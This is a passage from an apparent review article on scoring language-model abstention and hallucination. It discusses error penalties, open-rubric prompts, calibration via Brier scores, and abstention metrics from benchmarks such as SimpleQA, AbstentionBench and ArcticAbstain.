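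This reply fails when two models tie at a penalty within the range that people disagree about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview tie at a penalty of 1.15. With a penalty of 1, o1-preview leads by 1.8 points per hundred questions, and with a penalty of 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by about 22. A ranking by net score does not show how close the chosen penalty is to the one that would reverse the order. Publishing the penalty at which neighbouring models change places would show this, and requires only the counts of right and wrong answers.

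High penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the test. If the grader marks a right answer wrong, the model loses 1 + L points. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faults, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. Suppose a model answers every question correctly but the grader marks it wrong on that 3%. With a penalty of 9 it scores 70 out of 100, and with a penalty of 99 it scores −200. Whitehead and colleagues checked manually and found that such mistakes didn't change their rankings even at a penalty of 100, but a tester who wants to use a large L on a new test would need to repeat that check.

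### Users and errors that differ

Even a well-chosen penalty suits only some uses. Artificial Analysis' benchmark announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt which might fail can be useful in other contexts, such as coding a new feature. A published score uses a single value of L, though a programmer and a pharmacist need different ones.

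The obvious remedy is to report scores at several penalties, as Whitehead and colleagues did. Their rankings changed with the penalty. When the trained network decided whether to decline, VisualBERT beat ViLBERT at penalties of 1 and 10, but ViLBERT scored higher at 100, with 5.4 against 4.8. However, each result comes from a single trained model.

Evaluators who change the penalty need to adjust the model's behaviour as well as recalculate its score. CLIP-ViL scored 8.0 at a penalty of 100 because the researchers had chosen a stricter cut-off for that penalty. With the cut-off for a penalty of 1, it would have scored about −860, judging from the published figures. A chatbot whose developer has built in one level of caution likewise doesn't adjust to the penalty, so a low score at a high penalty may only mean that it was answering as if the stakes were low.

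Errors also differ in severity, even for a single user, yet a drug dose that is off by 1% and one that is off by a factor of ten both lose L points. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to different types of error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule for any loss, so that a model declines when the expected loss from answering reaches the penalty for declining. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the penalty for declining vary from case to case. The penalty could then be higher for a patient who can't reach a pharmacist, and so loses more from an abstention, than for one who can.

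Suppose a model is 90% sure of a dose, with an 8% chance of a harmless slip that loses 1 point and a 2% chance of a dangerous error that loses 50. Its expected score is 0.90 − 0.08 − 1.00 = −0.18, so it should decline to answer. With a uniform penalty of 1, the same answer would have an expected score of 0.80. A scoring rule can include unequal penalties, but someone has to set the penalty for each error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assessing different harms is challenging, and a benchmark with thousands of questions would need thousands of such judgements. A uniform penalty is defensible for trivia, where few errors are dangerous, but not for a test that mixes trivia with medicine.

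### Knowledge and restraint in one total

With a penalty of 1, Model B, which declines some questions, scores 40. A model that answers everything and gets 70 right and 30 wrong also scores 40, as does one that gets 40 right and declines the rest. Models with the same score can therefore differ in both accuracy and how often they give wrong answers. When Artificial Analysis published its first results, it attributed Anthropic's lead on the index to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

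Publishing the three counts beside the total solves part of the problem. A tester who also knows the model's forced-answer accuracy can calculate how many points it lost through its decisions about when to answer, because a model that declined exactly the questions it would get wrong would score that accuracy. At a penalty of 1, CLIP-ViL scored 55.5 against a ceiling of 70.0. Of the missing 14.5 points, it lost about 5.3 in credit it would have earned on questions it declined and 9.2 in penalties for wrong answers.

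The same calculation works for a chatbot tested twice, once normally and once with instructions to guess. Kalai and colleagues' figures give GPT-5-mini a net score of −4.8 under normal instructions and o4-mini a score of −56.2, a difference of 51.4 points. The two models' forced-answer accuracies differ by only 1.6 points, so almost all of GPT-5-mini's lead comes from abstaining.

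## Telling the model the stakes and varying them

The net scores of −4.8 for GPT-5-mini and −56.2 for o4-mini include a penalty that neither model was told about. A model answering a SimpleQA question isn't told whether an error loses no points, one point or nine. It scores well only if its usual caution happens to suit the penalty, so the score partly measures how well the developer guessed it. Stating the penalty in the prompt removes this guesswork, and varying it between runs shows whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

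### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how the tester scores errors and abstentions. The tester appends the scoring rule to each question. For plain accuracy, the tester tells the model that only fully correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure. For the net score, the tester tells the model that a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores −1, and that it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

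Their main experiment used the equivalent reward form of the rule, which gives t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, which corresponds to a penalty of 3, Model B gets 50 points for its right answers and 30 for its 40 abstentions, or 0.80 per question. This converts to (0.80 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.20 in the penalty form, the same as (50 − 3 × 10)/100.

The added text includes both the payoffs and the best policy. At t = 0.75, the policy is to abstain if the probability of being correct is below 75%. The model only has to estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the given threshold.

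Stating the rule also partly answers the objection that nobody knows the right penalty. A tester who deducts nine points without telling the model has to argue that a wrong answer is that harmful, but one who states the deduction in the prompt only has to argue that a good model follows the prompt, whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose testing at several penalties, and say that a model that does well at all of them demonstrates controllable abstention.

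### Four leading models at four penalties

They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They tested each model with and without the consistency check that had lowered all four models' accuracy when the prompt didn't mention scoring (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro). The table gives the average score per question under the other rules.

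| Model | Hidden rule, L = 1 | With check | Stated rule, L = 0 | With check | Stated rule, L = 1 | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check improved every score in the table by a statistically significant amount (P < 10⁻⁵). Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check.

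Two details weaken that conclusion. The check also helped all four models under the hidden penalty of 1, so penalising errors is enough to make the check raise scores, even when the model isn't told the penalty. The procedure also differed at L = 0, where the prompt told the model never to abstain. When its two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of declining, so Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 doesn't measure the effect of abstaining.

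Stating the rule made more difference to the models without the check. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 at a penalty of 1, and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. The order of the lower three models also reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 with the rule hidden, but came last with it stated. It had declined about a third of the questions when asked normally, while Grok 4 had answered nearly all of them, so Grok 4 had more to gain from being told that errors lose points. The researchers warn against treating the experiment as a controlled comparison of the four models, because they used default settings and did not adjust for cost.

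The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so their selective accuracy was below the 75% and 90% thresholds stated in the prompts. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

### Whether models respond to the price

Other tests have found weaker responses. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that wrong answers carried penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. A penalty of 0.1 justifies answering at about 9% confidence, while a penalty of 100 justifies it only above 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, abstention hardly changed across that range. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer did not help either.

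The earlier study *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them the points for right, wrong and refused answers. In two settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. In the other two, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. If a refusal earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 89%, 80%, 20% and 11%, respectively. A blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model should never refuse in the last two settings. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), leading models refused more as the penalty grew but did not follow the policy that would have maximised their scores.

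*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied all three payoffs. The model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, it then has to give its best guess. The researchers can therefore count how many wrong answers the abstentions prevented and how many right ones they withheld.

With α points for a right answer, −β for a wrong one and γ for an abstention, answering pays when

p > (γ + β) / (α + β).

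The table applies this formula to four sets of payoffs given to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| Right | Wrong | Declined | Answering pays when p is above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

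Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, although it should have made the model decline nearly every question it wasn't certain about. Multiplying the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered too often. At 40 points per abstention, it should never have answered, yet it gave 68% of the correct answers it had available.

Instructions that did not change the payoffs could affect coverage more than the penalty did. When Zong and colleagues added five general principles to the prompt, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 68% to 56%. An instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the coverage of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to 0.2%.

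Training a model against the stated threshold doesn't necessarily make it respond to that threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues put a random threshold in each training prompt and rewarded a small model according to the matching penalty. The model's refusal rate still barely depended on the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

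It isn't clear why Kalai and colleagues found a stronger response than Wang and colleagues did. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in their prompt, whereas a model told only the penalty has to derive it, but they also tried the penalty wording on a small scale and it seemed to perform similarly. The two teams also used different questions and mostly different models.

### Self-knowledge and instruction-following

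A language model that scores below zero at a penalty of 9 abstains too rarely, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is overconfident or not following the instructions. Moon separates three requirements. The model must treat abstaining as an available reply, apply the stated threshold to a probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability.

He tested these on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the threshold wording of Kalai and colleagues. At t = 0.75 the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. That rise does not by itself show that the models had started to follow the rule, which would make them abstain more as the threshold increased. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage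 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Moon also looked for decisions that contradict each other. A model whose beliefs don't depend on the threshold can't reasonably decline a question at 75% and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. Unless the stated threshold changed what the model believed, these reversals rule out a consistent policy, whether or not the model is overconfident.

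To remove self-knowledge from the test, he showed each model its own earlier answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether it should give that answer under the stated rule. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, though its abstentions on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. It could partly apply a probability it was given, but this hardly carried over to questions where it had to estimate the probability itself.

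These results come from one researcher and from models far weaker than GPT-5, and the leading models in the SimpleQA experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. The results still expose a weakness in the scoring. A model that declines every question scores zero at every penalty, which was enough to beat four leading models at penalties of 3 and 9, even though it has no control over when it abstains. A tester who claims controllable abstention needs to show that coverage falls as the threshold rises and that the model keeps answering the questions it gets right.

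A model can also follow an instructed threshold only partially. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open Google model, abstained more as the instructed threshold rose and as its own confidence fell. But it gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold.

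### Averaging over every threshold

If models apply a threshold poorly, the tester can ask them for a probability and apply the threshold afterwards. The two approaches are closely related, as averaging the open-rubric score over all thresholds shows.

Suppose a model attaches a confidence q to its answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model answers when q is above t. It therefore scores y at every threshold below q and t at every threshold above it. With t spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is

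∫₀^q y dt + ∫_q^1 t dt = qy + (1 − q²)/2.

Since y² = y, this can also be written as

(1 + y)/2 − (q − y)²/2.

The squared term (q − y)² is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Over a whole test,

average score = (1 + forced-answer accuracy − average Brier score) / 2.

For a fixed set of answers, accuracy is constant and the open-rubric score is a constant minus half the Brier score. Accuracy varies between models, so the Brier score alone would leave out how much each model knows.

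The average score also rewards a model for stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, its expected score is qp + (1 − q²)/2. This is highest at q = p, and any other q lowers it by (q − p)²/2. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.68 if it states 60% and 0.635 if it states 90%. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

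Model A, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, would average 0.60 if it stated 100% confidence every time, because it would never decline. It would average 0.68 if it stated 60% every time. If it stated 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one, it would average 0.80, the highest average possible with 60 right answers. A model that always declines would average 0.50.

Spreading thresholds evenly is still a judgement about stakes, because it gives half the weight to penalties below 1 and only a tenth to penalties above 9. Wu and colleagues also tried a spread concentrated at the two extremes, which leads to a logarithmic score that penalizes confident errors more heavily.

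The choice between rewards and penalties does not affect how models rank at a single threshold, but it matters when scores are averaged over thresholds. Under the penalty form, a wrong answer given with confidence q then scores q + ln(1 − q), which is −3.6 at 99% confidence and falls without limit as q approaches 1. Under the reward form, the same error at 99% confidence scores about 0.01, and no answer can score below zero. Honest reporting is the best policy under both forms, but one very confident mistake can greatly lower a model's average under the penalty form.

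### Stated probabilities in place of abstentions

The rival view is that a model should always give an answer and a probability, and the user should decide what to do with them. A pharmacist and a quiz player could then apply different thresholds to the same reply. The tester wouldn't need to rerun the model for each penalty, and the model wouldn't need to follow an instruction about stakes.

Wu and colleagues took this approach after training on stated thresholds failed. They also asked leading models for their confidence on SimpleQA. The last column below applies the average-score formula to their figures.

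| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.436 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.327 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.178 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.214 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.310 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.341 | 0.36 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest accuracy and the worst Brier score. GPT-5 ranks third on accuracy but first on the average, because its stated confidence is much more informative. GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-4B score below 0.50, so a user who applied thresholds to their stated confidences would do better on average by ignoring their answers.

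The small Qwen model's results show why both accuracy and confidence need reporting. Training on mathematics problems cut its Brier score on these factual questions from 0.762 to 0.341. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration separately from facts. That fairly describes the improvement, but the model was still far too confident. It was right 6% of the time, so it could have got a Brier score of about 0.05 by stating 6% confidence for every answer.

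Applying the threshold outside the model improves decisions. Wang and colleagues replaced each model's own choices on Humanity's Last Exam with the best policy for its stated confidence. At penalties of 10 and above, scores rescaled for the size of the penalty ranged from −0.86 to −0.52 with the models' own choices, and from −0.46 to just below zero with that policy. All ten models improved, but none would have done as well as a model that declined every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and its average calibration error was about 50 percentage points.

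Using labelled questions to correct the probabilities can help. Moon estimated each small model's chance of being right from how it judged its own answer, then rescaled the estimates using the labels. With this correction, an outside threshold of 0.5 beat the "I abstain" instruction for all 12 models. At 0.75, the two methods did not clearly differ when the labels came from the test questions, and the threshold did worse when he calibrated on trivia questions and tested on PopQA. Zong and colleagues found that, at equal coverage, ranking answers by stated confidence separated right from wrong slightly better than GPT-5 mini's own decisions under their full prompt, but worse than the other two models' own decisions.

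*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) collected a model's confidence in an answer and then, as a separate step, let the model submit the answer or abstain. The confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A user who reads "90%" as the chance that an answer is correct may partly be seeing how likely the model is to submit the answer.

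Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. In one of their examples, a model that gives only false answers with 0% confidence has no calibration error. In another, a model that gives only right answers with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has a calibration error of 100%.

The average over thresholds handles both examples sensibly, giving each model 0.50, the same as declining every question. But it assumes that nobody acts on an answer whose confidence is below their threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and that withholding such answers may be better in many applications. A stated probability works as well as an abstention if software hides every answer below the threshold. But if a chat window shows the false answer with "10%" beside it, the reader has to decide to disregard it, and the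 Brier score doesn't measure whether readers will.

### Questions that come without a price

Chatbot users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows every stated threshold could still be reckless when a user asks about a drug dose without mentioning the stakes. An open rubric can't detect this because it states how serious an error is, which the model would otherwise have to judge. Kalai and colleagues suggest that hidden rubrics with penalties suited to each question could test whether a model recognises which errors are serious, though someone would have to assess the harms first.

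The open-rubric result is more directly useful to a company that builds a product on a model. A hospital, for example, can put its threshold in the instructions sent with every question, and it then relies on the model to follow them.

Testers can also estimate the error penalty implied by a model's behavior when none is stated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B was at first allowed to abstain without being given a confidence threshold. It tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39% and to abstain below that. That threshold corresponds to an error penalty of about 0.63, so by default the model behaved as if the penalty for a wrong answer were smaller than the reward for a right one.

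## Checking each abstention against a label

A dog owner asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but leaves out the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a question that a model should not answer. The right response doesn't depend on the penalty for an error, because no dose can be correct until the owner supplies the weight.

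If a test mixes questions a model should decline with ordinary ones, and someone labels each question "answer" or "decline", the tester can mark every abstention right or wrong, whereas the net score gives them all zero. The tester also doesn't need to choose a penalty or obtain a confidence score.

### Six measures from one table

Suppose Model M takes a test of 100 questions, half of them answerable.

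| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 answerable questions | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 unanswerable questions | none possible | 20 | 30 |

Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. A warranted abstention here is one on an unanswerable question, and six measures follow:

- abstention precision = warranted abstentions / all abstentions = 30/35 = 86%;
- abstention recall = warranted abstentions / unanswerable questions = 30/50 = 60%;
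- abstention F1, the harmonic mean of the two = 2 × 30 / (35 + 50) = 71%;
- abstention accuracy = (right answers + warranted abstentions) / all questions = 65/100 = 65%;
- abstention rate = all abstentions / all questions = 35/100 = 35%, or one minus coverage;
- over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions / answerable questions = 5/50 = 10%.

Model M seldom declines without cause, but it answers two fifths of the questions it should decline.

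The 35 right answers don't affect precision, recall or F1. If Model M had got all 45 of its answers to answerable questions wrong, its F1 would still be 71%, but its abstention accuracy would fall from 65% to 30%. A report of F1 therefore also needs a measure of how often the model's answers are right.

### The same names for different quantities

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the same five counts but defines recall differently. Its denominator also includes wrong answers to answerable questions, which treats those questions as ones the model should have declined. Model M's recall becomes 30/(10 + 20 + 30) = 50%, and its F1 becomes 63%.

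This definition has the odd effect of penalising both a wrong answer to an answerable question and the abstention that would have prevented it. Suppose Model M instead declines one of the ten answerable questions that it got wrong. Recall rises slightly because there is one fewer missed abstention, but precision falls because the question is labelled as one the model should have answered. The two changes cancel, and F1 stays at exactly 60/95.

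The survey cites Feng, Shi and colleagues' *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) for both precision and recall, but their label describes the model's would-be answer instead of the question. They first had each model answer every question, and counted an abstention as warranted if that answer was wrong. Suppose that, of the five answerable questions Model M declined, it would have got two right and three wrong. Under this label, 33 of its 35 abstentions are warranted, so its precision is 94%. It should have declined 63 questions in total, so its recall is 52%. The two measures are consistent with each other because they use the same label.

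A label on the question is the same for every model, but a label on the would-be answer varies by model because a more knowledgeable model has fewer questions it should decline.

Other papers calculate precision and recall with a right answer, rather than an abstention, as the "positive" outcome. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this, following *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) among others. Precision is then the share of given answers that are right, which is selective accuracy, and recall is the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly.

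| Convention | Precision of Model M | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions positive, label on the question (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 86% | 60% | 71% |
| Abstentions positive, wrong answers added to recall (*Know Your Limits*) | 86% | 50% | 63% |
| Abstentions positive, label on the would-be answer (Feng and colleagues) | 94% | 52% | 67% |
| Right answers positive (Nguyen and colleagues) | 54% | 70% | 61% |

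The differences can be much larger on real tests. Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 FaithEval questions that the accompanying text can't answer. No right answer is possible, so F1 as they define it is zero for every model, and they print a dash. With their abstention method, GPT-5.1 declined 70% of these questions. Its F1 would have been 82% if they had treated abstentions as the positive class.

The reverse happens on HotpotQA, where every question comes with passages that support an answer. GPT-5.1 without the method had an F1 of 0.93 and declined only 0.1% of the questions. An F1 for abstentions would be zero for any model, because abstaining would never be warranted.

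"Abstention rate" has two meanings. *Know Your Limits* and *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* use it for the share of all questions that the model declines, as above. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for recall, which is the share the model declines among only the questions that require abstention. Model M's abstention rate is 35% in the first sense and 60% in the second.

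### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory built AbstentionBench because earlier tests usually covered one kind of unanswerable question and judged abstentions in different ways. They reviewed 82 datasets from the literature and chose 20, with over 35,000 questions. Sixteen cover general subjects, including web searches, medical questions and moral dilemmas. Four cover mathematics and science, and the team made three of these by deleting everything before the final question in existing problems. The benchmark includes both versions of each of these problems, and the model should answer the original but decline the shortened one.

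The team grouped the datasets into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Example of a question to decline |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* |
| Stale | The current audience score of a television series |
| Subjective | Who the most innovative living inventor is |
| Underspecified context | How fast a ladder slides, without the details of the ladder |
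| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, without naming the team |

AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly, so a model counts as abstaining if it corrects a false premise, asks what the user means or gives several viewpoints. A small language model grades the responses, and the researchers checked its grades against human labels.

The 20 models tested include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and many open models. All are now several generations old. Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the team focused on recall. The table shows averages over all datasets for nine of the models.

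| Model | Correctness of answers | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, answered more than a quarter of the questions it should have declined. The averages cover a wide range of results, from nearly perfect recall on a set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical test with the patient's details removed. Model size made almost no difference. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only two points higher.

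The paper's subtitle refers to its finding about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 are ordinary models that were further trained to reason this way, so each can be compared with its original model. Their answers became more accurate, but recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. The "24%" in the abstract matches the average of these drops in percentage points. Relative to the original recall, the drops are 30% and 39%.

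Recall also fell on the mathematics and science questions, the subjects this training targets. In the ladder problem, s1.1 identified that the length was missing, tried several lengths and then chose a multiple-choice option anyway. Letting s1.1 reason longer before answering raised its accuracy, but recall stayed level on one set of word problems and fell on another.

Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning in general. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had the same average recall as the non-reasoning Llama 3.3 70B, but only OpenAI can compare o1 with its version from before reasoning training. Changing o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results. On the stripped GPQA questions, its recall was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

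Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the low recall to an inability to reason about uncertainty, but some of their evidence suggests that the models recognise more unanswerable questions than they decline. The models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning chains than in their final answers, and a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without significantly reducing precision. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can tell internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

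### Newer models on six of the datasets

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to abstain and compared it with three commercial models on one AbstentionBench dataset per scenario. The table gives the commercial models' abstention recall.

| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Unknowns (unknowable answers) | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| BBQ (missing facts about people) | 100% | 84% | 96% |
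| FreshQA (answers that change) | 73% | 36% | 20% |
| UMWP (faulty maths problems) | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| QAQA (false assumptions) | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| KUQ (controversial questions) | 86% | 93% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 14 to 56 unanswerable questions per dataset, so most differences between the models could be due to chance. The low recall on maths problems and false assumptions is harder to attribute to chance because all three models show it. The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, came within seven points of Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on every dataset and was slightly ahead on two. This is consistent with the earlier finding on size, but the model's special training makes the comparison a poor test of size alone.

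Outdated labels may explain the large gap on FreshQA, though Pan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's result to overconfidence. AbstentionBench marks a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024, after the original models' training data ended. Unless somebody updates the labels, a newer model that has learned the new answer loses recall for giving it.

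Precision can also rule out an explanation for low accuracy. Gemini 3 got only 50% of the answerable controversial questions right. Its precision on that dataset was 100%, so it didn't decline any answerable questions. The lost accuracy must have come from wrong answers, not from the severe over-abstention that Pan and colleagues blamed.

### Changing the mix of questions

Half of the questions in Model M's test were unanswerable. Suppose it takes another 100-question test in which only 10 are unanswerable, and it answers and declines each type at the same rates as before, with the same accuracy. It would get 63 of the 90 answerable questions right, get 18 wrong and decline 9. It would answer 4 of the 10 unanswerable questions and decline 6.

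| Measure | 50% unanswerable | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 60% | 60% |
| Over-abstention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Abstention precision | 86% | 40% |
| Abstention F1 | 71% | 48% |
| Abstention accuracy | 65% | 69% |
| Abstention rate | 35% | 15% |
| F1 with right answers positive | 61% | 72% |

One F1 falls by 23 points and the other rises by 11, although the model hasn't changed. Recall and the over-abstention rate are each calculated within one type of question, so they stay the same, but only if the questions within each type stay equally hard. The survey's version of recall would still fall from 50% to 21%.

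The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions also affects how to interpret AbstentionBench's high precision. In MediQ and the three stripped datasets, every unanswerable question has an answerable twin, so about half the questions are unanswerable. A model with 66% recall and a 2% over-abstention rate would have 97% precision on such a test. If only one in twenty of its users' questions were unanswerable, the same rates would give 63% precision, and more than a third of its abstentions would be on answerable questions.

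When the label records whether the model's answer would have been right, the difficulty of the questions affects how often abstaining counts as correct. Feng and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer each question repeatedly and abstain when its answers disagreed too much. Its abstention F1 was 0.55 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.88 on Knowledge Crosswords, a much harder set of puzzles that combine several facts. The higher score need not reflect better judgement. When Mistral-7B did answer, it was right 60% of the time on MMLU and only 21% of the time on the puzzles. It would have got most of the puzzles wrong, so nearly any abstention on them was warranted.

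Abstention accuracy depends on how well the model does on the underlying questions, although Feng and colleagues describe it as independent of this. A model that never declines has an abstention accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy. ChatGPT came very close to this in their MMLU results when it stated a probability for each answer and declined when that probability was below a cut-off. It declined almost nothing, and its abstention accuracy was 69% with an F1 of 0.6%. Another method challenged ChatGPT with conflicting answers from other models and made it decline if it kept changing its answer. Its selective accuracy was 95%, compared with 69% under the first method, but its abstention accuracy was only 60%, because it also withheld many right answers.

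Recall has the opposite weakness. Model C, which declines every question, has 100% recall on any test and would lead the AbstentionBench table. Focusing on recall was reasonable for models that rarely declined an answerable question, but it wouldn't be for a model trained or prompted to raise its recall.

F1 doesn't fully prevent this. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, Model C's precision is u and its recall is 1, so

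F1 = 2u / (1 + u).

This is 18% when a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, 67% when half are, and 95% when nine tenths are. On the last test, Model M would score 74%, well below a program that always replies "I don't know".

### A paired test in Arctic science

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents ArcticAbstain, a benchmark of 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings from Arctic research papers. Each question has two versions, so the benchmark has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One version offers the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so the model should abstain. Eight models answered each version three times.

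The difference between a model's abstention rates on the two versions is its recall minus its over-abstention rate. It measures whether the model responds to the removal of the right answer, separately from its overall tendency to abstain. Model C would score zero. The F1 in the last column uses the definitions in *Know Your Limits*.

| Model | Declined, right answer present | Declined, right answer absent | Difference in points | Abstention F1 |
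|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 | 0.618 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 | 0.465 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 | 0.134 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 | 0.464 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 | 0.029 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 0.021 |

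The models differ enormously in how often they abstain but only slightly in how they respond when the right answer is removed. Removing it changes the abstention rate by about 5 points on average, and the change is statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1 after correcting for testing eight models. F1 mostly reflects how often a model abstains overall. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 have almost the same F1, even though removing the right answer changed Fable 5.1's abstention rate four times as much as Sonnet 5's.

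Model C would have an F1 of 0.667 on this test, higher than any of the eight models. Its abstention accuracy would be 50%, second only to Astra's 54%.

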